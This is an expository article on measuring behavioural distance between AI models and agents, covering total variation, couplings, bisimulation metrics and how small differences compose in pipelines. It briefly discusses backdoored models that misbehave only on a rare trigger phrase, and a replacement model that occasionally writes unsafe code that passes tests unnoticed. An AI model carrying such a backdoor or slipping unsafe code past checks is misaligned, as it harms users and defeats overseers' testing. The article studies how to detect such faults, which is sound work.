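# Behavioural distance between AI models, and how small differences grow under retries and repeated sampling

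## When do two AI models behave almost the same?

Behavioural distance is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how differently two systems behave as seen from outside. At distance 0, no outside observer can tell them apart. Computer scientists developed the idea to compare programs and network protocols that involve chance. It also applies to AI models, whose outputs involve chance too.

Suppose a firm wants to replace the model in its product with a cheaper one. It runs the new model through the old one's tests, finds a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, and makes the switch. But tests usually call a model once per question, while the product may call it thousands of times in a single job, retry until some check passes, or draw fifty answers and keep the one that looks best. Whether a difference too small to notice on one call stays that small depends as much on the surrounding system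 as on the two models.

Providers sometimes replace a model without the customer's knowledge. Customers of commercial model APIs (the interfaces through which programs call a model) choose a model by name and receive only text, so *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for detecting replaced models, has to rely on that text alone. A model's output can also change when the provider leaves its weights untouched. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) list different GPUs, different ways of batching requests, lower numerical precision and bugs among the causes. They say that two servers supposedly running "the same model" can differ meaningfully, and they set out to measure by how much.

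### One call, one probability distribution

A language model may give different answers to the same question, so comparing two models means comparing how probable each possible answer is. For every input, meaning the prompt and whatever else the caller supplies, a model has a probability distribution over outputs. These distributions fully describe the model's behaviour as seen from outside, so two models count as identical if their distributions match on every input, even if their architectures and training data differ.

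An output here is the whole response to one call. Language models write in tokens (words or fragments of words), and each token has its own distribution, but the distance between whole responses is not simply the sum of the distances between tokens. Price and colleagues name this as the main technical obstacle to measuring the distance between whole responses. The symbol δ always stands for the distance per call.

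Fix one input, and write A(S) for the probability that model A's output falls in some set S, such as "answers that contain a phone number". The total variation distance between A and B is the largest gap that any set can produce:

TV(A, B) = max over all sets S of |A(S) − B(S)| = ½ Σ |A(y) − B(y)|,

where the sum runs over single outputs y. The half is there because probability that leaves one output has to turn up at another, so the sum counts every shift twice.

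The definition covers every set of outputs, so if δ is 0.001, no pass rate, refusal rate or rate of rude replies on that input can differ by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the same holds for rates that nobody thought to measure. However, two models can match on one measure and still be far apart. If one model answers in English and the other in French, and both are right 70% of the time, their accuracy is identical but their distance is 1. Price and colleagues criticise audits that rely on task accuracy for the same reason, since two models can be about equally correct and still differ a good deal in style, length and quality.

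### Coupling

There is another way to read the number, and most proofs about repeated use rely on it. A coupling is a way of running two random systems side by side so that each keeps its own probabilities while they agree as often as possible. (Strictly, any joint run that preserves both sets of probabilities counts as a coupling. The ones with a lot of agreement are the useful ones.)

If one model passes a test with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.31, independent runs of the two disagree 42.4% of the time. Nearly all of that disagreement comes from randomness within each model, since two independent runs of the first model disagree 42% of the time. Suppose instead that both models use the same random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first passes if the number is at most 0.30, and the second passes if it is at most 0.31. Each model keeps its own pass rate, but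 they disagree only when the number falls between 0.30 and 0.31, which happens 1% of the time. This 1% is also their total variation distance.

The same result holds for more than two outcomes. Roch (2023), in *Modern Discrete Probability*, proves that under every coupling the chance of disagreement is at least the total variation distance δ, and that for finite sets of outcomes some coupling achieves this minimum. For each output, the overlap is the smaller of the two models' probabilities, and the overlaps add up to 1 − δ. With probability 1 − δ, the coupling draws one output in proportion to the overlaps and gives it to both models. Otherwise, it draws each model's output in proportion to that model's excess probability over the other. So if δ = 0.001, A and B can be coupled to return the same output 999 times out of 1,000.

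Speculative sampling uses this to make language models faster. A small draft model proposes tokens, and the large target model accepts or replaces each one so that the final text follows the target's distribution exactly. *Accelerated Diffusion Models via Speculative Sampling* (2025) identifies the accept-or-replace step as a coupling with the most agreement possible. The chance of accepting the next draft token is therefore 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models at that point, as *TVP* (2026) notes. The rest of the draft is discarded at the first rejection, so a larger total variation distance means more computing time.

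### What surrounds the model

A context is everything that calls a model and uses its outputs, such as a retry loop, a program that picks the best of several answers, or an agent that edits files. C[A] denotes the context C with model A inside it. The firm in the opening example wants to know how far C[B] is from C[A], but it has measured only how far B is from A.

Gebler, Larsen and Tini (2016), in *Compositional Bisimulation Metric Reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi*, state the general requirement that close components be approximately interchangeable, so that C[B] is close to C[A] whenever B is close to A. The older theory required only that swapping components that behave identically leave the whole unchanged. Exact equivalence is too strict to be very useful for systems with probabilities, because a tiny error in measuring a probability is enough to make two components inequivalent.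 They measure closeness with a bisimulation pseudometric, a distance defined recursively for systems that act over many steps.

If a context makes a single call and the two models' outputs are within total variation distance δ, the overall results are also within δ. Roch shows that processing an output can never increase the distance. The reason is that the two models' outputs can be coupled so that they differ with probability at most δ. When the outputs match, the context processes them in the same way, so the overall results match too. This holds however elaborate the processing is, even if the context feeds the answer into a million lines of code. A second call gives the models another chance to differ, so the bound then has to depend on the number of calls N.

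### Refinement goes one way

Total variation is symmetric, meaning that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. People who replace a model usually care about the direction of the change. If the new model solves more problems than the old one, they don't need to guard against that difference.

The one-sided notion is refinement. For each input, fix a set F of forbidden outputs, say code that deletes a user's backups. B refines A if, on every input, B produces a forbidden output no more often than A does. Approximate refinement allows some slack:

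B(F) ≤ A(F) + δ, on every input.

If the total variation distance is at most δ on every input, approximate refinement follows for any F. The converse does not hold, because a model that answers every prompt with an apology refines almost any other model perfectly, yet its distance from a useful model is close to 1. Refinement claims are only about harm, so a buyer who also wants the product to work needs a separate claim about usefulness.

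The asymmetry depends on someone having named F in advance. If any set of outputs might turn out to be the forbidden one, the slack has to cover the worst set, so even an operator who cares about only one direction needs slack equal to the total variation distance. Roch's proof of the half-sum formula shows why. The outputs that B produces more often than A gain exactly as much total probability as the remaining outputs lose, so the largest gap is the same in both directions.

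### Average difference and worst difference

So far the input has mostly stayed fixed. A test suite has many inputs, and its result is nearly always an average over them. Refinement has to hold on every input, which can be a far stricter requirement than holding on average.

Suppose the distance between A and B, averaged over the test inputs, is 0.001. The distance could be 0.001 on every input, or the models could be identical on 999 inputs in 1,000 and have nothing in common on the last. The average can't separate these cases, but it does limit how common large differences are. At most 1% of the test inputs can have a distance of 0.1 or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. This limit doesn't help in a setting where one of those inputs comes up constantly. A model with a backdoor, which misbehaves only when the prompt contains some rare phrase, has a tiny average difference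 from a clean copy but a worst-case difference near 1, and anyone who knows the phrase can trigger the misbehaviour.

*What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is about comparing AI agents that write literature reviews, defines two versions of a distance between whole agents. One averages over a distribution of tasks, and the other, the uniform version, takes the largest value over all tasks with nonzero probability. The underlying distance compares agents over many steps and is not total variation, but the choice between average and maximum is the same.

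Their theorem about swapping one stage of a pipeline for another assumes that the old and new stages are within a fixed distance of each other at every input the benchmark can reach, not just on average. Most theorems of this kind need a similar assumption because the proof swaps the component in the middle of a running system, where the input is whatever the earlier steps produced. An average over test questions puts no useful limit on the difference at that particular input.

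A tester cannot feasibly check every input to a language model, and in a pipeline it can be hard to check even a few. Han and colleagues point out that in the published pipelines they study, outsiders can read the material passed between stages in the logs but cannot set it, so they cannot run a middle stage on an input of their choosing. Their "every input" also includes only inputs the benchmark reaches, so the theorem does not apply when an agent enters situations the benchmark never produced.

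### Models A and B

In the example used throughout, a model writes a piece of code and a checker, here a suite of unit tests, accepts or rejects it. The output can be correct code, which passes, a harmless failure, which does not pass, or unsafe code that passes anyway, such as code with a security hole that no unit test covers. Model A never produces unsafe code that passes. Model B, its replacement, does so once in 1,000 calls.

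| | Correct | Harmless failure | Unsafe but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, model A | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Easy task, model B | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% |
| Hard task, model A | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Hard task, model B | 0.01% | 99.89% | 0.1% |

The distance on the easy task is half the sum of the three gaps:

½ × (|0.3 − 0.3| + |0.7 − 0.699| + |0 − 0.001|) = ½ × 0.002 = 0.001.

On the hard task it is

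½ × (|0.0001 − 0.0001| + |0.9999 − 0.9989| + |0 − 0.001|) = 0.001.

Sorting outputs into three kinds is a form of processing, so it could hide a larger distance between the raw texts. The example assumes that it doesn't, because both models fail harmlessly in the same ways and succeed in the same ways. If these two tasks are the only inputs, 0.001 is both the average and the worst difference.

The two models can be coupled so that they write the same code in 999 calls out of 1,000. In the remaining call, A fails harmlessly and B writes the unsafe program. If the forbidden set is unsafe code, B approximately refines A with δ = 0.001, and A refines B with δ = 0.

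The usual alternative to total variation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities. It becomes infinite when one model can produce an output that the other never does, which Price and colleagues consider a drawback. For A and B, it is infinite in one direction and about 0.001 in the other.

Ordinary testing would probably not reveal a problem. B passes the easy task 30.1% of the time against A's 30%, so the replacement looks slightly better. On the hard task B passes eleven times as often as A (0.11% against 0.01%), which could be mistaken for a major improvement. Testers would also probably miss the unsafe code in a small sample. In 200 calls, the number that *API-TAIL* uses for one audit, there is an 82% chance that it would not appear at all.

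We write u for the chance that a call produces an unsafe output that the checker accepts, and c for the chance that it produces a correct one. For model B in the table, u is 0.001 on both tasks, while c is 0.3 on the easy task and 0.0001 on the hard one. An unsafe output is 300 times rarer than a correct one on the easy task and ten times more common on the hard task. The distance between A and B is the same on both tasks because c is the same for both models on each task and cancels out of the sum.

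## How is the distance between systems that act over many steps defined?

Total variation distance compares two models on a single output. An agent that repairs software produces a long series of outputs as it reads files, runs commands and tries again after errors. Two agents can match for thirty steps and then diverge, or differ slightly at every step. A distance between them therefore has to account for the next move, the situation it leads to, and everything that can follow. The theory begins with the simpler question of when two such systems behave exactly alike.

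### Exact bisimilarity

A labelled Markov chain is one of the simplest systems that act over many steps. It has a finite set of states, a label on each state and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. An outside observer sees the labels but not the states. For an agent, the state is everything its future depends on, such as the conversation so far and the files on disk, and the label is whatever a user or a monitoring program can see.

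Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label and move to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. One way to show this is to divide all the states into groups. If the members of each group share a label and have the same probability of moving into any given group, then states in the same group are bisimilar. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, trace the idea to Kemeny and Snell's work on Markov chains, which Larsen and Skou adapted to chains with labels. Engineers merge bisimilar states to shrink a model before they verify it, since merging them changes nothing that an observer could notice.

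Bisimilarity is too strict for comparing real systems. Take a machine that beeps, and after each beep continues with probability 0.5 and otherwise stops. A second machine that continues with probability 0.5001 is not bisimilar to the first, and neither is a third that continues with probability 0.99. The definition doesn't capture how much closer the second machine is to the first than the third is. Someone who restarted the second machine whenever it stopped would have to listen to about 100 million beeps before its departure from 0.5 reached two standard errors.

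Giacalone, Jou and Smolka proposed in 1990 to replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. Their version requires the probabilities to match to within some ε at each step. In 1999, Desharnais, Gupta, Jagadeesan and Panangaden introduced the distance that is now standard, and they gave a fuller account in 2004. They built it from a logic whose formulas take values between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. Van Breugel and Worrell defined the same distance by how much probability must be moved and how far, which is the easiest definition to calculate with.

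### The cost of moving probability

Comparing two states requires comparing their distributions over next states. Total variation distance does this poorly because it treats any two different states as completely different. If one agent always moves to state u and another always moves to state v, the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is 1, even if u and v differ only in the wording of a comment. The distance would also be 1 if v were a state in which the disk had been wiped.

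The Kantorovich distance takes the resemblance between states into account. It starts from a cost d(u, v) between single states and finds the least average cost of turning one distribution, π, into the other, π′:

K(d)(π, π′) = min over couplings ω of Σ ω(u, v) · d(u, v).

A coupling here works as a shipping plan, in which ω(u, v) is the amount of probability that goes from u to v. If two distributions differ only in that 0.1 of the probability sits on v instead of u, and d(u, v) is 0.02, the Kantorovich distance is 0.002. Total variation would charge the full 0.1. The two agree when every pair of different states costs 1, because the cheapest coupling is then the one that agrees most often. (Another family of distances compares probabilities by their ratio instead of their difference.)

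### The recursive equation

The costs between states are what the theory was looking for in the first place, so the definition has to refer to itself. For labelled Markov chains, Fatmi and colleagues state it as follows, with τ(s) for the distribution over the states that can follow s:

d(s, t) = 1 if s and t have different labels,

d(s, t) = K(d)(τ(s), τ(t)) otherwise.

The distance between two states is the maximum possible if they look different. Otherwise, it is the distance between their futures, under the coupling of those futures that makes this distance smallest.

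One can solve the equation by starting with a distance of 0 between every pair of states and repeatedly applying the rule to all pairs at once. After the first round, pairs with different labels are at distance 1 and all others are still at 0. The second round adds differences that show after one move, the third adds those that show after two, and so on. The distances never fall and never exceed 1, so they converge. Their limit is the least fixed point, the smallest distance that satisfies the equation.

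The definition specifies the least solution because the equation can have more than one. For example, if two machines each have a single state and both always show the same label, the equation reduces to d = d, so 0.7 satisfies it as well as 0 does. Taking the least solution gives 0, and in general it ensures that two states are at a positive distance only if some visible difference accounts for it.

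The result is a bisimulation pseudometric. It is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and is 0 exactly when the two states are bisimilar. It can be 0 for two different states, so it isn't strictly a metric.

Gebler and colleagues use a version for systems in which actions take the place of labels, and in which a state may offer several actions or several ways of performing one. If one state can perform an action that the other cannot, their distance is 1. Otherwise, whenever either of them can perform an action and land in some distribution π, the other must be able to perform the same action and land in some π′ with

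λ · K(d)(π, π′) ≤ d(s, t).

The distance is the smallest d that meets this condition for all pairs. The discount factor λ is a number up to 1 that shrinks a difference for each step it lies in the future.

### A chain worked by hand

Gebler and colleagues work through a small example like the beeping machines. State s performs an action a (the beep), then returns to s with probability 0.5 and stops with probability 0.5. State t performs the same action, then moves to s with probability 0.5 + ε and stops with probability 0.5 − ε.

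A stopped machine can't beep, so the distance between s and the stopped state is 1. Now couple the two next moves. With probability 0.5 both machines go to s, and with probability 0.5 − ε both stop. In the remaining case, with probability ε, the machine that began in t goes to s while the one that began in s stops. Only that case costs anything, so the Kantorovich distance is ε. Multiplying by λ gives

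d(s, t) = λε.

For ε = 0.0001 and no discounting, the distance is 0.0001. The pair that bisimilarity simply called different is now a ten-thousandth apart.

In that example t turns into s after one beep, so the two machines differ only once. The second beeping machine keeps its probability of 0.5001 for as long as it runs. To model it, let t′ return to itself instead of to s. With probability 0.5 the coupling now leads back to the pair (s, t′), which is where it started, and the unknown distance appears on both sides:

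d = λ(0.5d + ε), so d = λε / (1 − 0.5λ).

Without discounting, the distance is 2ε. Iterating from 0 gives 0, ε, 1.5ε, 1.75ε and so on, approaching 2ε. The factor of 2 arises because the coupled machines go through two rounds on average before at least one stops, and each round has a chance ε of a split.

### Discounting

Setting λ = 0.9 only reduces the distance between the two beeping machines from 2ε to about 1.64ε. Discounting has a much larger effect when systems diverge late. Suppose two agents behave identically for 50 steps, and then one deletes the customer's data and the other doesn't. Their distance is 1 without discounting, about 0.6 with λ = 0.99, and 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, with λ = 0.9.

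Using a discount factor λ is equivalent to assuming that the run stops with probability 1 − λ after every step. At λ = 0.9 the average run lasts ten steps, which may be reasonable for a short chat but is a strange assumption for an agent that works overnight. A difference that appears at the first step is not discounted. In Gebler and colleagues' version, if λ is below 1, the distance is 1 only when one system can perform an action at the first step that the other can't, and every other distance is at most λ.

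Setting λ below 1 still has mathematical advantages, because the equation then has only one solution and each round of the calculation multiplies the remaining error by at most λ. The undiscounted distance is harder to work with, and it can jump when a probability changes by an arbitrarily small amount.

### Two ways to read the number

A distance of 0.05 is only useful to a system's owner if they know what it means. The undiscounted distance has two equivalent interpretations, both of which can be stated without fixed points.

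Fatmi and colleagues show that the distance d(s, t) is the lowest probability that the two systems ever reach states with different labels, taken over all couplings, which are ways of running the systems side by side one step at a time. At a distance of 0.05, the systems can be coupled so that their labels match forever in 95% of runs.

Coupling two systems step by step is one way of coupling their complete runs. The distance is therefore at least the total variation distance between the complete sequences of labels, by the coupling inequality, which Roch proves. It can be larger, as with the two beeping machines, where the distance is 2ε but the total variation distance between their complete runs is about ε.

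Total variation distance and bisimulation distance can differ a lot. For example, two agents might each work for a while and then answer yes or no with equal probability. One picks its answer at the start and keeps it hidden, and the other picks at the end. Their transcripts have the same probabilities, so the total variation distance between them is 0. Their bisimulation distance is ½, because once the first agent has picked its answer, any coupling with the undecided one gives a mismatch half the time. This difference doesn't matter to someone who reads only transcripts. It does matter in a context that saves an agent's state half-way and runs several copies from there, because copies of the first agent always give the same answer, while two copies of the second disagree half the time.

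The second reading is about logic. A formula in this kind of logic assigns each state a value from 0 to 1, and the building blocks are labels, maxima, subtraction and an operator for the average value after the next step. Fatmi and colleagues give the example of the probability of eventually reaching an orange state. Its value is 1 in an orange state, and elsewhere it equals its own average value one step later. For every formula φ,

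|φ(s) − φ(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

In their example, two states are 0.05 apart and an analyst can tolerate errors of 0.1, so the analyst needs to evaluate φ on only one of the states, whatever φ is. If "orange" means "unsafe code has passed the tests", an analyst who has calculated that risk for an old agent knows the new agent's risk to within d.

Formulas can also refer to probabilities partway through a run, which lets them distinguish the agent with the hidden answer from the undecided one. One such formula gives the gap between ½ and the chance, after the first step, of an eventual yes. That chance is 0 or 1 for the agent that has already chosen, so the gap is always ½. The undecided agent's chance is still ½, so its gap is 0. The two values differ by ½, which equals the bisimulation distance.

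Both readings depend on what the labels record. If they record only whether the tests passed, replacing some of a model's correct programs with unsafe ones that also pass leaves it at distance 0 from the original, provided nothing visible changes later.

### Keeping one direction

A bisimulation pseudometric is symmetric, so, like total variation, it counts an improvement as a difference. Gebler and colleagues' definition is symmetric because each system must match every move of the other. If only the second system has to match the first's moves, the result is a simulation distance, which measures how well the second system can imitate the first.

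Refinement needs a simulation distance in which only forbidden states count. Let t be a state of the new system and s a state of the old one, and define

r(t, s) = 0 if the old system is in a forbidden state,

r(t, s) = 1 if the new system is in a forbidden state and the old one is not,

r(t, s) = K(r)(τ(t), τ(s)) otherwise,

again taking the least solution. By the same reasoning as before, r is the least probability, over step-by-step couplings, that the new system reaches a forbidden state before the old one does. It follows that

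P(new system ever reaches a forbidden state) ≤ P(old system ever does) + r(t, s).

This is approximate refinement for a whole run, with r in place of δ. For a single call to models A and B, r equals the slack found earlier in each direction. The triangle inequality still holds as long as the order of replacement stays the same. If a firm moves from one model to a second and later to a third, the slack between the first and the third is at most the sum of the slacks for the two moves.

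### Decision processes

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup brought these distances into artificial intelligence in 2004. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a decision-maker chooses actions and collects rewards. Rewards take over the role of the labels. For a decision-maker with a fixed policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions), the equation becomes

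d(s, t) = |R(s) − R(t)| + λ · K(d)(P(s), P(t)),

where R is the immediate reward and P the distribution over next states. Two states that look nothing alike are close if they pay about the same now and lead to states that do so too. The difference in total discounted reward between s and t is then at most d(s, t). This distance can exceed 1, because rewards add up over the steps. The original version doesn't fix a policy: it compares the states under each available action and keeps the largest difference.

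A computer can solve such equations directly when there are only a few hundred states. But the state of a language-model agent is its conversation so far, and nobody can list all possible conversations, let alone the probability of each continuation. Most agent tasks also don't provide a reward at every step. Three papers from 2026 adapt the idea to language-model agents, each by dropping a different part of it.

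### An agent's distance from itself

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, replace the difference in reward with a difference in meaning. They run one agent twice from the same conversation and compare the two runs turn by turn. Each pair of actions scores 0 if they mean the same thing, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. Recursive Semantic Divergence is the expected sum of these scores, with the score at turn k multiplied by λᵏ. They use λ = 0.8, so the sum can range from 0 to 5.

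GPT-4.1 judged the pairs. The runs came from two benchmarks for tool-using agents: 30 runs on each of 13 airline customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, and 8 runs on each of 29 general tasks from ToolSandbox. A small neural network then learned to predict the total from the conversation so far, so new situations can be scored without further runs. Abichandani and colleagues also prove that a low score limits how much an agent's next actions can vary. If the score is 0.1, two independent next actions contradict each other at most 10% of the time, and at least 80% of the agent's choices fall into a single class of equivalent actions.

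They used the score as a training signal to make small Qwen models more consistent. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, the directly measured divergence fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but barely changed on τ²-bench (0.873 before training, 0.875 after). An agent that always fails in the same way also gets a perfect score, and in one τ²-bench test case the trained model moved toward consistent failure. Its average progress on the task fell from 0.375 to 0.125 while its results became less spread out.

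The method measures one agent's randomness, but it doesn't extend well to small differences between two agents, because it compares independent runs where a bisimulation pseudometric would use the best coupling. Abichandani and colleagues take this shortcut from Castro, Kastner, Panangaden and Rowland (2021), because independent samples are easy to collect and the best coupling can't be obtained. On the easy task, independent runs of models A and B give different kinds of output 42.07% of the time, compared with 42% for two runs of A, so the 0.1% of unsafe code barely shows. Subtracting the average of A's disagreement with itself and B's disagreement with itself leaves about one part in a million, because the result depends on the square of the gap between the models.

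The judge's errors also limit the precision of the measured distance. In 1,602 pairs, both actions called the same tool with the same arguments, yet GPT-4.1 labelled 2.3% of them as contradictions. That rate is more than twenty times the difference between A and B, and by Abichandani and colleagues' error bound, mistakes at each step can add up to five times their size at λ = 0.8. Comparing actions by turn number also counts some harmless differences. If one run books the hotel and then the flight, and the other books them in reverse order, the first two turns both score as contradictions even though the customer ends up with the same trip.

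### Distances without running the agents

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, compare two agents by the probabilities each gives to a fixed set of recorded actions. An agent here is a language model together with its harness, the program that manages its history, planning and reasoning. For each action in a recorded run, the researchers compute how likely the agent would have been to take it at that point. The logarithms of these probabilities, minus the agent's own average, are its coordinates on the map. A new agent can be placed on the map without any runs of its own, because the recorded actions are enough.

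The target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two agents' distributions over complete runs. That divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations that the first agent reaches when it runs. For agents that are nearly identical, Fujikawa and colleagues prove that it is approximately

½ × (average number of steps) × (distance on the map)².

Fujikawa and colleagues checked this on eight models in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment. Each model ran the same 988 tasks and scored every run of the others, which gave a direct measurement of the divergence for 28 pairs. The map put the pairs in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but its estimates exceeded the measured divergences by a median factor of 7.5. Different language models are usually too far apart for the approximation to apply, so they use the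 distances only to say which agents are closer than others.

They then mapped 100 open-weight models using 500 ALFWorld runs (10,388 steps in total) from two models. They predicted each model's success rate on new ALFWorld tasks from its position on the map and the results of the other 99. These predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual success rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions from the number of parameters. In ALFWorld, a model's five nearest neighbours on the map also took sequences of actions more similar to its own than the five models closest to it in success rate did. This difference disappeared by about the thirtieth neighbour.

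All of this depends on what the recorded runs contain. If the records are model A's outputs on the easy task, they never include unsafe code that passes the tests. B's fault then shows only in the probability of harmless failures, which is 0.699 for B and 0.7 for A. From these scores, the formula for the step-by-step map estimates a divergence of about 0.0000002, while the true value is about 0.001 in one direction and infinite in the other. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that the two agents have exactly the same set of possible actions, but this is the case that concerns a buyer worried about a new kind of misbehaviour. The method also can't place a model on the map if its provider doesn't return the probabilities of a given text.

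### A recursive distance between whole agents

Han and colleagues stay closest to the original equation. Their distance compares two histories, h from one agent and h′ from another, and the agents need not share tools, states or internal structure:

d(h, h′) = (1 − λ) × (difference now) + λ × (Kantorovich distance between next steps).

For agents that write literature reviews, "difference now" compares the papers each agent has collected, the evidence and outline built from them, and the remaining budget. The distance between two next steps is β times the difference between their labels plus (1 − β) times d for the resulting histories. The labels describe each step in common terms, such as the type of action and its effect, so an agent that finds the same papers with a different search tool can be close to the original. The comparison need not include an agent's private reasoning. Because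 the Kantorovich distance uses the coupling with the smallest expected distance, an agent is at distance 0 from itself however random it is, which is not true of Recursive Semantic Divergence.

The two weights discount the future more heavily than λ does alone. A difference between the states of the work is multiplied by λ(1 − β) for each step it lies ahead. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, for example, the factor is 0.45 per step, or about 0.0003 over ten steps. A review agent delivers its report at the end, so the distance between two agents whose work differs only in the final report can be very small.

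Han and colleagues define a separate property, ε-substitutability, for deciding whether one part of a pipeline can replace another. Two versions of a part are ε-substitutable if a calculated bound guarantees that exchanging them changes the distribution of final outputs by at most ε in Kantorovich distance. The definition uses no discounting and ignores differences in intermediate results.

Their experiments use a benchmark of 2,042 biomedical articles, with 50 evaluation tasks. The resulting rankings are based on differences in score, not on the recursive distance. They compare two systems only if both had the same inputs and the same underlying model, which ruled out 11 of the 21 possible comparisons among seven published pipelines. They could not test the substitution bound on these pipelines because the middle stages don't accept outside inputs.

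The bound is the difference between the two versions of a part, multiplied by a factor for each later stage. Each factor is how much that stage can amplify a difference in its input. If two later stages can each double a difference, a gap of 0.001 between the parts may grow to 0.004 in the final output. A firm therefore can't determine its ε by measuring only the part it wants to replace.

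## Which ways of combining systems keep a small distance small?

A firm that swaps one part of a system wants to know how much the whole can change. Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999) posed a general form of this question in *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems*: if a real component is close to an ideal one, does every program that uses the real component stay close to the same program with the ideal one? They illustrated the question with a 1990s case from Lucent's 5ESS telephone switching system, in which one component detected faults in the connections between switches. The component responded to alarms from another system, which researchers could treat only as a black box. The researchers modelled the alarms as random and showed that the component behaved as desired with very high probability.

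The older, exact version of this property, for bisimilar parts, is called congruence. Deng, Chothia and colleagues (2005), in *Metrics for Action-labelled Quantitative Transition Systems*, extend it to distances. Their intuition is that two systems should be closer the more identical parts they have, so putting two different components into the same surroundings should never increase the distance between them. Some ways of combining systems meet this standard, and others meet only a weaker one.

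### Four properties

An operator is a way of building a whole out of parts. Write d₁, d₂ and so on for the distance between each old part and its replacement, and D for the distance between the old whole and the new one. Gebler and colleagues compare four properties, from strongest to weakest:

- An operator is non-extensive if D is at most the largest of the parts' distances.
- It is non-expansive if D is at most their sum.
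- It is Lipschitz continuous if D is at most K times their sum, for some fixed number K.
- It is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance on the whole, there are non-zero tolerances on the parts that guarantee it.

Each property implies the next. Suppose all ten parts of a system are replaced, and its owner wants D to be at most 0.01. If the operator is non-extensive, each replacement can be up to 0.01 away from the original. If it is non-expansive, each can be up to 0.001 away, and if it is Lipschitz continuous with K = 5, each can be up to 0.0002 away.

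Uniform continuity guarantees only that, for any tolerance on the whole system, there is some allowance for differences in its parts. The allowance may shrink much faster than the tolerance, but the same allowance must work for all possible parts. Otherwise the owner would need a new proof for every replacement.

### Bounds for operators that use each part once

Gebler and colleagues calculate a bound for each of the standard operators. The middle column below gives a rough software equivalent.

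| Operator | Software pattern | Bound on D, no discounting | Bound on D, discount factor λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action prefix | A fixed step, then part i with probability pᵢ | Σ pᵢdᵢ | λ Σ pᵢdᵢ |
| Nondeterministic choice | A router controlled from outside | max(d₁, d₂) | max(d₁, d₂) |
| Probabilistic choice | A router that picks at random | max(d₁, d₂) | max(d₁, d₂) |
| Sequential composition | A two-stage pipeline | 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) | the larger of d₁ + (λ − d₁)d₂ and d₂ |
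| Synchronous parallel composition | Two agents working in lockstep | 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) | d₁ + (1 − d₁/λ)d₂ |
| Asynchronous parallel composition | Two agents working at their own pace | 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) | the larger of d₁ + λ(λ − d₁)d₂ and d₂ + λ(λ − d₂)d₁ |

(With discounting, the last three formulas need distances below 1. If either agent in a parallel pair is at distance 1 from its replacement, or the first stage of a pipeline is, the bound is 1.)

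All six operators are non-expansive. The first three are also non-extensive, because a prefix or a choice runs only one of its parts, so only that part's difference can show. A pipeline or a pair of agents runs both parts, so a difference in either can show.

Each distance d in the table covers a part's whole run. It equals the per-call distance δ for a stage that calls a model once, but it can be far larger for an agent that calls a model many times.

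A random router often keeps the distance smaller than the table suggests. Desharnais and colleagues show that if a router sends a fraction r of requests to one model, replacing that model changes the whole system by at most r times the distance between the old and new models. If a firm moves 5% of its traffic from model A to model B, and the two are 0.001 apart, its service changes by at most 0.00005. Raising B's share from 5% to 25% adds at most 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.0002.

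Gebler and colleagues have to use the maximum because their router picks at random only when both parts can perform the requested action. If only one of two models accepts images, every image goes to that model. For a customer who sends only images, the distance is that model's full distance, even if the model handles little of the total traffic.

Whether an operator keeps a small distance small also depends on which distance is used. Desharnais and colleagues define an asymptotic distance, which ignores how systems start and compares only their long-run behaviour. Prefix and parallel composition never increase this distance, but probabilistic choice can. Two systems that differ only at the start give different evidence about which branch the router took, and that evidence can still affect predictions after a long run.

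### Proving one of the bounds

The bound for two agents in lockstep, without discounting, follows from the coupling interpretation of the distance. If an old agent and its replacement are at distance d₁, there is a step-by-step coupling that keeps them matched forever with probability 1 − d₁. The second agent and its replacement have a coupling that does so with probability 1 − d₂. Run these two couplings independently of each other. Together they couple the old pair of agents with the new pair, and everything matches with probability (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂). Since D is the lowest mismatch probability that any coupling achieves,

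D ≤ 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂.

This argument covers systems whose only choices are random. Gebler and colleagues also allow an outside user to choose actions, so they compare the systems one move at a time, again combining two couplings independently. Their proof has a small flaw. It assumes that the function 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) is concave, but the function equals 1 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1) and only 0.75 halfway between them. The bound still holds, because the step needs only the fact that the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages.

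The bound is also tight, as some systems reach it exactly. In Gebler and colleagues' example, each old agent performs one action and finishes. The replacements perform the same action but then have probabilities d₁ and d₂ of getting stuck. The new pair finishes only if neither agent gets stuck, so D is exactly 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂). Gebler and colleagues give similar examples for every row of the table, so improving these bounds requires knowing more about the parts than their distances.

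A software pipeline needs a slightly different argument, because its second stage usually receives the first stage's output, whereas in the process calculus the second part just starts when the first finishes. Let d₂ be the largest distance between the old and new second stages on any input. The first stages can be coupled to agree with probability at least 1 − d₁. When they agree, the second stages receive the same input, so they can be coupled to agree with probability at least 1 − d₂. This gives the same bound, even if the first stage usually sends the inputs on which the two second stages differ most.

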